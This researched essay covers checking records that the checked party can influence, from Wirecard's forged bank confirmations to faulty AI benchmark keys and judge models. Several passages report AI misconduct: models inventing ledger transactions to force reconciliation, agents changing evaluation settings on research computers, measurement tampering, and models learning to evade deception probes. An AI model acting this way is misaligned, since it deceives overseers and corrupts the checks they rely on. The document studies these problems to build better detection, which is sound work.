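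| | Large companies | Small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Commit fraud | 10% | 20% |
| Share of frauds detected | 60% | 15% |
| On the list | 6% | 3% |

A model trained on this list would predict twice as much risk for large companies as for small ones, although small ones commit fraud twice as often. Dividing both predictions by the same detection share preserves the mistake. The register of Swedish pensions has a similar problem with employers that seldom check their own reports. Some evidence suggests that detection does differ between large and small companies. When Dyck and colleagues repeated their comparison on companies with less than $750 million in assets, the ratio for class actions was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for large ones. They suggest that lawyers have less reason to sue a company that can't pay much.

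### Separating committing from detecting

Some researchers model fraud and its detection separately. One equation predicts whether a company commits fraud, perhaps from its profits and how it pays its managers. A second predicts whether anyone would detect the fraud, perhaps from later falls in the share price. A company gets onto the list only if it commits fraud and someone detects it. A program looks for the pair of equations that best explains which companies are on the list.

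To tell the equations apart, researchers need something that affects detection but not the decision to commit fraud, or the reverse. A surprise increase in the SEC's budget would work, because it couldn't have influenced frauds that had already begun. If listed frauds then double among small companies but rise by only a tenth among large ones, detection at small companies must have had more room to improve. But the increase doesn't directly show how many frauds remain hidden. Estimates of that number depend on the shape of the curve researchers assume, unless they also have a group in which detection is nearly complete, as Dyck and colleagues assume for Andersen's former clients.

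Dyck and colleagues compare their results with three such models. They infer from Wang and colleagues' study of 3,297 newly public companies that 10% to 15% committed fraud. Hahn and colleagues estimated that 15% of companies committed misconduct of the kind that the SEC investigates. Zakolyukina modelled chief executives' decisions to manipulate accounts, and estimated that 73% did so and that only 6% of manipulation was detected. The closest comparison from the Andersen study is 41% of companies misreporting, with a third of cases detected. The definitions differ, but the fivefold gap in detection rates suggests that the estimates depend heavily on the models' assumptions.

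### Scoring a detector on an incomplete list

A model that estimates hidden fraud well may score no better in a test that counts hidden frauds as honest companies. *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* (2025) tests whether machine learning detects accounting fraud better than logistic regression does, using Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2022. If such a test counts only detected frauds as fraud, the model that scores best may be the one that best predicts which companies get caught.

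The formulas for apparent precision can correct a score when the listed frauds are a fair sample. Suppose the SEC lists about half of the relevant frauds, in line with the ratio of 0.52 for enforcement releases. The erratum's counts of 10 and 8 frauds would then become roughly 19 and 15 among about 360 flagged companies. Both models would look more precise, but their ranking would stay the same because a correction that uses one detection rate for all companies can't reverse it.

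Jain and colleagues hid known labels at random, which tests a method only when the hidden labels are a representative sample of the known ones. A more demanding test would hide them in a realistic pattern. For example, a developer could remove most of the frauds at small companies from the training data and then count how many of those the detector finds. Even this test can't measure how well the detector finds frauds unlike any that investigators have caught.

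Waiting helps with frauds that come to light slowly. A researcher can publish a detector's predictions now and score them in ten years. This also rules out the kind of leak that affected the Delphi case. For frauds that would otherwise never come to light, researchers need a group of companies that has been examined unusually closely. They could train a detector on accounts up to 2000 and test it on Andersen's former clients, whose list of frauds is probably much more complete. But that group has only 13 enforcement releases, so recall would change by about eight percentage points if the detector caught one more or one fewer.

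A regulator could create a better test by investigating companies at random, including ones that no detector had flagged. If 10% of large companies commit fraud, 200 such investigations would find about 20 frauds if the investigators missed none.

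## What if the party being checked also writes the records?

Investigators can examine a company closely and still miss a fraud if the company supplies the documents. Wirecard, a German payments company, was worth €24.6 billion when it joined the country's main share index in September 2018, according to Fortune (2020). It became insolvent in June 2020 after admitting that half of its stated revenue and €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist.

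### Wirecard

Wirecard referred some customers to partner companies, which processed their card payments. On paper, these partners owed Wirecard large fees and paid most of them into accounts that a trustee in Asia managed for Wirecard. When the *Financial Times* questioned whether the customers existed, Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate, rather than its regular auditor, EY.

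KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) shows why the trust balances in Wirecard's ledger agreed with the balances that the trustee had confirmed to the auditor. Wirecard did not track individual payments into the accounts. Each quarter, its bookkeepers took the balance from the trustee's latest confirmation and made a single entry that brought the ledger up to that figure, so the ledger would have matched any number the trustee had written.

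KPMG also received more than 200 million records of card transactions from December 2019 and compared them with the partners' statements. The totals differed by at most 0.017%. KPMG reported no significant doubts so far about the data's authenticity, but stressed that its work was unfinished. The data came from a Wirecard platform, and KPMG never got the partners' contracts with the merchants, so the close match was weak evidence that any shopper had paid any merchant.

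Bank statements would have been better evidence. The partners supposedly paid roughly €1.1 billion from 2016 to 2018, but only €85 million, about 8%, went to accounts whose statements KPMG could check, and those accounts were at Wirecard's own bank. KPMG could not check the rest, and the trustee had stopped answering questions. KPMG concluded that it could neither confirm the revenue nor rule it out. Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) still said that the revenue had been verified to the standard of an annual audit, and listed the trustees' confirmations among the evidence.

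By then a new trustee had supposedly moved the money to two other banks. EY had scans of confirmations from both, dated March 2020. When KPMG's investigators visited one of the banks that month, a branch employee told them that the bank held the money for Wirecard. KPMG still wanted the departments that handle such inquiries to reply to it directly in writing, but the pandemic delayed the replies.

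In June, EY asked two Philippine banks, BDO and BPI, about the documents. BPI's chief executive learned of the request on 15 June and told Reuters that the certificate was clearly "spurious" (BusinessWorld's *Very clear Wirecard deposit certificate was 'spurious', BPI CEO says*). BDO found forged signatures of its officers on the document it received (Free Malaysia Today's *Wirecard crashes 40% as search for missing US$2.1 bil turns to Philippines*, 2020). Wirecard was not a client of either bank. The governor of the Philippine central bank said that, according to an initial report, none of the money had entered the country (DW's *Wirecard's missing billions 'not' in the Philippines*).

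When KPMG asked Wirecard for the authorisation for a €50 million payment from 2018, it received more forgeries. The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reports that the former head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, forged documents about the payment in early 2020, which then went to KPMG and EY. He denied any part in the wider fraud. Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, has argued at his trial that he was also a victim, but the judges called this defence baseless in September 2026, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. The court expects to give its verdict on him and two co-defendants on 14 January 2027 (Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026)).

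### How much a match proves

A match between two records is strong evidence for a claim only if the records would be unlikely to match when the claim is false. Suppose 10% of companies that report a certain kind of deposit are lying, and an honest company's records match 99% of the time. If a bank replies directly to the auditor, perhaps 5% of the liars will get a matching reply. A match then lowers the chance that the company is lying from 10% to 0.6%. But if a lying company writes both records, they will also match 99% of the time, and the chance stays at 10%.

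A comparison is therefore useful only if at least one side is beyond the control of the party being checked. Auditors rank evidence by source for the same reason. But contacting an outsider is not always enough, as KPMG's visit to the bank branch illustrates. The auditor has to choose how to make contact and reach someone with the authority to answer.

### Figures that are harder to fake

When auditors can't get an outside record, they can look for figures that the company would find hard to falsify. A retailer can invent sales more easily than shops, because anyone could visit a shop to check that it exists. Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman (2009), in *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk*, tested whether companies that inflate their revenue can be detected because they report much slower growth in such figures than in revenue.

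The fraud group consisted of companies the SEC had charged with falsifying revenue in at least one annual report. Auditing students matched each company with an honest competitor and collected data on non-financial measures of capacity, such as the number of shops or the floor space of factories. The researchers measured growth from the year before each fraud to its first year, and subtracted the growth in these measures from the growth in revenue.

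NC State's *Failing The Sniff Test* compared revenue growth with employee growth at 110 fraudulent companies and 110 honest ones. The two rates differed by about 20% at the fraudulent companies and 4% at the honest ones. This gap still helped to separate the groups after the researchers accounted for other known signs of fraud. The comparison of other measures covered 50 companies in each group.

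These figures are less independent than they look, because companies publish them in the same annual reports as their revenue. The method works only if fraudsters neglect to adjust the figures or fear that someone will count the shops. The results suggest that the companies in the sample hadn't adjusted them systematically, but a company that expects this test has more reason to. An auditor can restore some independence by visiting the sites or checking payroll tax records.

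The design also makes the test look more precise than it would be in practice, since half the companies in the sample were fraudulent. Suppose a threshold flags 60% of fraudulent companies and 20% of honest ones. Its precision would be 75% in a matched sample, but only about 8% in a population where 3% of companies commit fraud. Honest companies can be flagged because many grow faster than their workforce by raising prices or buying better machines.

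A later study by Brazel, Jones and Lian used data from outside the company. It compared several benchmarks on 429 fraud cases from 1994 to 2014 and on companies with no known fraud. The best indicator of fraud was the difference between a company's revenue growth and its industry's, according to NC State's *Study IDs Best ‘Red Flags’ Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud*. A company can't easily change its industry's total. The two benchmarks that auditors used most, last year's balances and relationships within the company's own accounts, were poor indicators and sometimes didn't work at all.

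### Logs that reveal later changes

Some forged records are backdated, such as a document written in 2020 to make it look as if a payment was authorised in 2018. A tamper-evident log can expose these. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Even a tiny change to the text produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, as in this invented warehouse log.

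| Entry | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chairs received | none | 7c1 |
| 40 desks received | 7c1 | e52 |
| 12 lamps received | e52 | 09b |

If someone later changes 40 desks to 60, the fingerprint of that entry becomes, say, a4f, which doesn't match the e52 stored with the lamps. Correcting the stored value would change the lamp entry's fingerprint too. An auditor who has kept only the latest fingerprint, 09b, can therefore detect a change to any of the three entries. Without the auditor's copy, the keeper of the log could write a whole new chain undetected. Haber and Stornetta proposed linking fingerprints in this way in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991).

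Such a log would have helped with some of the evidence at Wirecard. The company told KPMG that it had no formal minutes of its quarterly meetings with partners in 2016 and 2017, yet EY supplied minutes of those meetings on 23 April 2020, four days before the date of KPMG's report. The minutes may have been genuine. If Wirecard had logged its documents in those years and EY had kept the fingerprints, KPMG could have checked whether the minutes existed at the time.

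But an entry that was false when it was written stays false. If the 100 chairs never arrived, the log preserves a fictitious delivery, and if someone leaves out a delivery, the log shows no gap. Logging the trustee's confirmations would have proved that nobody altered them after they arrived, but not that they were true.

Auditors can falsify records too, or adjust their tests to suit a client. Soon after the Enron scandal, Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi (2004), in *Restoring Auditor Credibility*, proposed a read-only "black box" log of the auditor's own system. A third party would control the log, which would record what auditors did, including their dealings with managers and their choice of tests and models. If an auditor raised the threshold for an alarm just before a suspicious payment, a reviewer could see the change and ask for the reason, though the log wouldn't show whether the reason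 was good.

### Why perfect detection can backfire

*Organizing Data Analytics* (Alonso and Câmara, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which an organisation might be better off without the ability to detect every false report, because people who can't falsify a test's result may design a less informative test instead.

In the model, an executive decides whether to adopt a manager's new product. The manager designs the test, reports the result, and wants the product adopted whether it is good or bad. Suppose there are 360 proposals, of which 90 are good. A good product is worth 1 to the executive, a bad one 0, and keeping the existing product 0.75. The executive should therefore adopt a new product only if it has at least a 75% chance of being good.

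If the executive always sees the true result, lying is pointless. The manager instead designs a lenient test that every good product passes, along with as many bad ones as possible without making a pass unconvincing. If *p* is the share of proposals that are good and *t* is the executive's threshold, the share of bad products that pass is:

share of bad products that pass = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *t*) ÷ *t*]

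Here the chance that a bad product passes is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine, so 30 of the 270 bad products pass. Of the 120 products that pass, 90 are good, which is exactly 75%. The executive adopts all 120, for a total value of 90 + 0.75 × 240 = 270. Keeping the existing product in all 360 cases would also be worth 270, so the test has no value to the executive even though every report is true.

Alonso and Câmara find that the executive does best in this example with an audit that reveals the true result only 80% of the time and rules that let the manager tamper freely in one case out of nine but deter tampering in the rest. If the test were perfectly accurate, the manager would report 30 of the 270 failures as passes. The audit would expose 24 of these, and the executive would adopt the 90 good products and six bad ones.

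| Products adopted | Lenient test | Accurate test |
|---|---|---|
| Audit always reveals the result | 120 (30 bad) | 90 (none bad) |
| Audit reveals the result 80% of the time | 96 (24 bad) | 96 (6 bad) |

The manager no longer prefers the lenient test because its passes are only just convincing enough for the executive to adopt a product. Any chance of tampering makes an unconfirmed pass too doubtful, so the executive adopts only the 80% of passing products whose results the audit confirms. The manager gets 96 adoptions with either test, and a slightly weaker audit would make the accurate test strictly better for the manager. The executive's total value rises from 270 to 288, close to the 292.5 the executive would get by knowing every product's quality.

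This result depends on the manager controlling the test. If the executive or an unbiased analyst could design it, perfect auditing would be best. Alonso and Câmara doubt that companies can always arrange this, because designing a good test takes knowledge that the business unit has. At a minimum, they recommend that different people design the test and report the result. This helps even if both people want the product adopted, because the designer no longer bears the cost of tampering and has less reason to prefer a lenient test.

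The executive must also commit to the weak audit in advance, because once the manager has designed an accurate test, the executive would prefer to audit every result. A manager who expects that will design a lenient test. The conclusion can also change when there are more than two options. In an earlier version of the paper, Alonso and Câmara (2021) found that a perfect audit may be optimal if the executive can also scale the business down.

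The model gives a theoretical result about incentives, which is a poor reason to tolerate forged bank letters. It is more useful for showing that a test can be uninformative even when its records are secure. Anyone who relies on an accurate report of a test also needs to know who designed the test and what it could have missed.

### AI agents that keep the books

AI agents can now do work and also write the record of it. The research company Penrose tested this in 2025 with AccountingBench, in which language models kept the books of a real software company through a year of transactions. At the end of each month, the models had to make the ledger agree with outside records such as bank balances. Penrose then compared their work with that of human accountants.

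After the first month, the best models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountants', according to Penrose, quoted in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. Each month began with the books the model had produced the month before, so mistakes accumulated, and by the end of the year the balances were off by more than 15%. When the ledger didn't agree with the outside records, some models added unrelated or invented transactions to remove the difference instead of finding its cause.

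The models couldn't change the bank balance in this test, but like the warehouse's control totals, it couldn't show whether each entry was real. Checking that requires an outside record of each transaction, such as a supplier's invoice. A reconciliation that balances only after an unexplained entry deserves more scrutiny than one that doesn't balance.

Newer models still make mistakes that don't show in their final journal entries. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes tasks written by more than 40 accounting professionals, each set at a fictional company at month-end. A model may notice a discrepancy early on, then leave it out of the final entry or contradict it. For the three best models, faulty reasoning was the main cause of 59% to 79% of failures. A supervisor who reads only the final entry can't tell that the model noticed a problem, even if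 the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

Developers can reduce this risk by having separate software record the agent's commands and run the final tests, but only if the agent actually can't change that software. In July 2026, OpenAI agents ran commands on the company's own research computers and changed evaluation settings, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

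### Measurement tampering

AI researchers call it measurement tampering when an AI system makes the measurements of its work look good without achieving the result they are meant to measure. The measurements might be test results, sensor readings or sales figures. Training that rewards good measurements can encourage tampering.

One possible defence is to find out what the system has computed about the result. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) called this problem eliciting latent knowledge in a report of the same name. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. If a thief steals the diamond but the camera image stays the same, the owners can't see the theft. The system may still represent the theft internally, because it has to predict what happens in the vault to protect the diamond.

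Suppose the owners train a second program, called a reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer whether the diamond is there. They train it on examples they labelled by watching the footage. A reporter that translates the system's internal knowledge would fit these labels well, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the footage would answer. Their answers differ only when the footage is misleading, and then the owners can't supply the right label. If a few misleading cases get into the training data with wrong labels, the reporter that imitates people will fit the data better than the one that translates.

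Christiano and colleagues considered ways to favour the honest reporter, such as preferring simpler programs. For each, they described a situation in which the method would still favour the imitator. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so their counterexamples don't show how often the problem would arise in practice.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues made the problem testable in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four datasets of text examples. Each example included several measurements of whether an outcome had occurred, and the researchers knew whether it had. In some examples, every measurement was positive although the outcome had not occurred. A detector had to separate these from the real successes, using some easier examples with trustworthy measurements. The best techniques beat simple alternatives on most datasets but left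 considerable room for improvement.

More encouraging results came from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then trained probes on questions without "Bob" and applied them to questions with it. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful settings. It recovered 75% on questions harder than those in the probe's training data, which is the more relevant figure for supervising work that people can't check.

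Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested probes on less artificial behaviour in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive ones. They still judged the probe insufficient as a robust defence. As with fraud detectors, researchers can score a probe only on the deception they already know about. Developers also have to keep the probe out of the model's training. If they reward the model for responses the probe doesn't flag, it may learn to avoid being flagged without becoming more honest.

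## How often are the answer keys for AI wrong, and what do automated graders do with a wrong one?

People who write answer keys for AI tests have little reason to forge them, but they still get many answers wrong. As models improved, test makers turned to questions that only a few specialists can answer, so few people can catch the specialists' mistakes. Audits from 2025 and 2026 found faults in at least a sixth of the questions in several leading tests, and in more than half of those in one.

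### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology answers using human review and AI analysis. It found that about 29% were wrong or misleading according to published research, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports. The experts who vetted the questions had spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answers fully. Scale AI, one of the exam's creators, later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%. Part of the gap may depend on how strict the reviewers were, since an answer can conflict with some papers and agree with others.

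Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Several AI models also attempted each question, and a team at Alibaba made the final decision. The team approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689.

The 73% figure overstates how many answers were wrong, because some repairs changed only the worked solution, which graders don't use. The models' scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 percentage points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer the team had changed, and by 10 points on all text-only questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of the text-only questions. The same calculation for six other models gives between 24% and 29%. The share of wrong answers is lower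 still, since some of the changes only corrected notation.

Some corrections are also debatable. In one method for speeding up a language model, a small model proposes words and a large one accepts or rejects them. One question was how often the large model would accept the proposals if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly below 100%, because chips round numbers differently when proposing words and when checking them. The team changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, but an engineer could defend the original answer.

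### Rejected answers in physics

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to find out why leading models scored so low on six physics tests. For four of the tests, including the physics part of HLE, reviewers examined 250 questions on which the graders had rejected every answer from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They attributed 143 rejections to a faulty question or key, 95 to a grader that failed to recognise a correct answer, and 12 to the model's own mistakes.

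One HLE question asks for the ratio of two quantities, each of which is 1 minus a cosine. The ratio can't be negative, but the key's answer was −√2. Its author did the algebra correctly but made an error in the final arithmetic. The right answer is 2 − √2. In another test, the grader compared formulas by how many edits would turn one into the other. It gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key had it as √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

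The reviewers looked only at rejected answers in these four tests, so their method has the same weakness as discrepant resolution in medicine. They removed 86 faulty questions from HLE's physics set and retested the model on the remaining 116, and its score rose from 47% to 79%. But nobody had reviewed the 104 questions that the model passed in the audit. If it had matched a wrong key on some of those, they stayed in the test and counted in its favour.

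The other two tests provide stronger evidence because the reviewers examined questions regardless of how the model had answered. CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions about the theory of solids and liquids, and 30 of them had a fault. The reviewers repaired 29 and dropped one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%. They also reviewed 56 of CritPt's 70 research-level problems and found faults in 21. According to Ansari and colleagues, Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 of CritPt's problem statements.

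The reviewers' labels are uncertain too. Two physics PhD students reviewed 196 of the 250 rejections and disagreed on 56. In 34 of these cases, they agreed the model had done nothing wrong and disputed only whether the error was in the key or the grader. In the other 22, one of them thought the model was wrong. A third review settled every dispute, but 22 is a lot compared with the final count of 12 model errors. The students also saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have made them more likely to side with the model.

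### Faulty tests of programming

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a real bug in an open-source program and has to fix it. The answer key is a set of automated tests that the model can't see, which the program's developers wrote to check their own fix. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 such problems, with three engineers for each, and kept the best 500.

Even this careful selection left many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one test requires a function called get_annotation, a name the description never gives, so a working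 fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

A model can still pass such a test if it has memorized the original fix from its training data, even though a competent programmer who hasn't seen the fix could fail it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized which version of the software introduced that parameter.

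OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation, as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200. Engineers working in parallel, five to a task, identified 249 as broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

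By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these probably have tests that accept an incomplete fix. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark.

The share of faults that auditors find depends heavily on which questions they review. In this table, a fault can be a wrong answer, an unclear question or a bad test.

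| Test | Questions reviewed | Faulty among those reviewed | Faulty among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, physics | 98 of 202, all rejected | 88% | at least 43% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 of 50 | 60% | 60% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 38% | at least 30% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, often failed | 59% | at least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731, flagged by a filter | 70% to 87% | 27% to 34% |

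### Why the same error rate matters more for a better model

Like the warehouse database in the earlier example, an answer key becomes less useful as the AI system it checks improves.

Suppose 3% of a key's answers are wrong, regardless of how hard the question is, and the grader always follows the key. Suppose also that a model's wrong answers never happen to match the key's wrong answers. If *a* is the share of questions the model answers correctly and *k* is the share of wrong answers in the key, then:

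measured score = *a* × (1 − *k*)

share of apparent failures caused by the key = *a·k* ÷ (1 − *a* + *a·k*)

| True accuracy | Measured score | Apparent failures caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 3% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 21% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 75% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 100% |

If 3% of the key's answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, while a model that had memorised the key would score 100%. Any score above 97% therefore means the model has matched some of the key's mistakes, as GPT-5.2 matched some of the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified.

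For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. To avoid disputes over equivalent formulas, they had the models work out numerical answers, which a program could compare with the key. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several problems. When the physicists who had contributed those problems rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and in every case the model's answer agreed with the corrected one. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, and each error left in the key would have lowered it by two percentage points.

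Even the one remaining failure is debatable. The problem gives a curve and asks for an equation that produces it, and Chandra and colleagues concede that their solution plays somewhat on the terms in the question.

Astra and a physicist could also have made the same mistake without anyone noticing. Matching wrong answers are unlikely by chance when the answer is a long decimal number. But some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, which makes shared errors more plausible.

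### Judge models with a false key

A program that looks for an exact match will always follow a wrong key. A judge model may not, because it can often answer the question correctly without the key. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving judge models false keys.

One study took questions from four public datasets and replaced each correct reference answer with a false one. It paired each question with two responses, one that agreed with the true reference and one that agreed with the false one. Thirteen judge models graded both responses, first with the true reference and then with the false one. For example, when the question is how many campuses the University of California has, the true reference is 10 and the false one is 126. A judge given the false reference is supposed to accept "126" and reject "10".

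Lee and colleagues count a verdict as accurate if it follows the reference, whether or not the reference is true. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with true references to 49.8% with false ones. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

By this measure, GPT-5 is the much better judge. It followed the instructions, and a judge that ignores a correct key is useless. But if the false references had been mistakes in a real key, GPT-5 would have applied nearly all of them. When verdicts are scored against the truth instead, the ranking with false references reverses, with GPT-5 at 4.7% accuracy and GPT-4o at 50.2%.

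The detailed results for SciQ show that GPT-4o's resistance is less useful than it looks. Some of the false references were random answers of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset, such as one number in place of another. Others were plausible mistakes, such as the claim that Iceland is made up of glaciers rather than volcanoes.

| Judge with a false reference | Random: accepts true answer | Random: accepts false answer | Plausible: accepts true answer | Plausible: accepts false answer |
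|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% | 3.6% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% | 6.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.9% | 30.3% | 36.5% | 94.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 76.9% | 47.1% | 59.2% | 97.3% |

When given a random false reference, GPT-4o rejected almost every answer, so it caught most of the false ones but would also have failed a model that answered correctly. The Llama and Qwen models were better at favouring true answers, although the study gives them lower scores than GPT-4o for doing so.

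Most of this protection disappears when the false reference is plausible. All four judges then accepted the false answer more often than the true one. Real mistakes in answer keys are more likely to be plausible ones, because an expert who gets a question wrong usually gives a believable answer.

The experiment probably also overstates how well judges would resist mistakes in a difficult exam's answer key. The researchers kept only the plausible references that all 13 judges identified as false, but judges often can't answer questions like those in HLE. When the researchers instead chose false references that matched a judge's own wrong answers, the judge graded almost as consistently as with true references.

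Judges were also more likely to follow a false reference on questions about facts that change quickly. This is reasonable, because the judge's own knowledge may be out of date. But answer keys also become outdated fastest on these questions, so judges are more likely to accept an outdated entry where such entries are most common.

### Telling the judge to obey

Clearer instructions helped only partly. On SciQ, when Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference, the gap between its accuracy with true references and its accuracy with random false ones shrank from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Asking the model to reason step by step before giving a verdict widened the gap to 66.2 points.

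The researchers read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a verdict against the reference. In all of them, the judge had drawn on its own knowledge. One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the false reference was Bing Russell, an American actor. The judge noted that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the response "Bing Russell" incorrect. Anyone who collected only the verdicts would have missed the most useful finding, that the key had a mistake, and recorded a failure by the graded model.

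### Judges that write their own key

If no answer key exists, a judge model can write one by answering the question first. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 judge models on 21 tasks, from school mathematics to creative writing. Each judge answered the question, then graded another model's response with its own answer as the reference.

A judge without a reference answer tends to be too lenient. Across all the tasks, the share of responses that judges marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, judges that got more than about half of the questions right graded better when they used their own answers as references. This did not help weaker judges.

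The method also ties the quality of grading more closely to the judge's own knowledge. Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between answering a question correctly and grading a response to it correctly, after allowing for whether that response was right. With the method, this correlation rose by an average of 0.35. That makes it easier to choose a judge, because the best problem solver will probably also be the best grader. But when the judge gets a question wrong, it may reject a correct response because it differs from the judge's own answer, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

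### Checking the answer and the key separately

Whether a judge should use the key or its own answers depends on which are wrong more often. Suppose 3% of the key's answers are wrong and the judge would get 10% of the questions wrong. If the judge always overruled the key when they disagreed, it would grade against a wrong answer on 10% of questions instead of 3%. With an easier test and a worse key, overruling could be better. In either case, a single verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't show that the judge and the key disagreed.

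It is safer to run two checks and record both results. One judge compares the response with the key and reports only whether they match. A second model answers the question without seeing the key or the response, and a program compares its answer with the key.

| | Second model agrees with the key | Second model disagrees with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Response matches the key | Pass | Ask an expert, since the response may repeat a mistake in the key |
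| Response doesn't match the key | Fail | Ask an expert, since the response may be right |

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 30 of them with wrong keys, and the second model answers 95% of questions correctly. It would disagree with the key on about 49 of the 970 questions with correct keys. If it never gives the same wrong answer as the key, it would also disagree on all 30 questions with wrong keys. An expert would have to review about 80 questions instead of 1,000, and would find every wrong key among them.

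This works only if the second model doesn't share the key's mistakes. Even a model from another company may share them, because it may have learned the same published key. OpenAI found that models from Google and Anthropic could also reproduce original fixes from SWE-bench Verified. An expert should therefore also check a random sample of the questions where the key and the models agree.

The final decision has to come from someone who can determine whether an answer is correct without relying on the key. In *TheoPhysEval*, the physicists who had written the problems redid their calculations. For programming, an engineer can run the rejected fix and see whether it repairs the bug. Sometimes nobody available can decide. Zhai and colleagues, for example, left 689 HLE questions unresolved and published them as a separate group, noting the expertise each one needs, so evaluators can report scores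 with and without them.

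## What does a model learn from a checker that is sometimes wrong?

Errors in an answer key give a finished model the wrong score. If developers use the same key in training, the errors also change the model. The harm depends less on the number of errors than on whether the model can learn to exploit them.

In the usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to each question, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training program then adjusts the model to make answers with above-average rewards for that question more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like those two. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. The program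 has no information about whether an answer is right other than its reward.

### Random mistakes

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *p*. The checker passes a share *m* of wrong answers (its misses) and rejects a share *a* of right ones (its false alarms). If the mistakes are random, a right answer passes with probability 1 − *a* and a wrong one with probability *m*:

average reward = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*m* = *m* + (1 − *m* − *a*)*p*

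If a checker passes 20% of wrong answers (*m* = 0.2) and rejects 10% of right ones (*a* = 0.1), a model that is right half the time gets an average reward of 0.55, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.62. The gap is 0.07, compared with 0.10 under a perfect checker, so the mistakes weaken the signal but don't reverse it. More accurate models get more reward as long as *m* + *a* is below 1. At exactly 1, right and wrong answers pass equally often. Above 1, wrong answers pass more often, and training should make the model worse.

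In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write Python programs while reversing some of the checker's verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| Wrong programs passed (*m*) | Correct programs rejected (*a*) | 1 − *m* − *a* | Problems solved after training |
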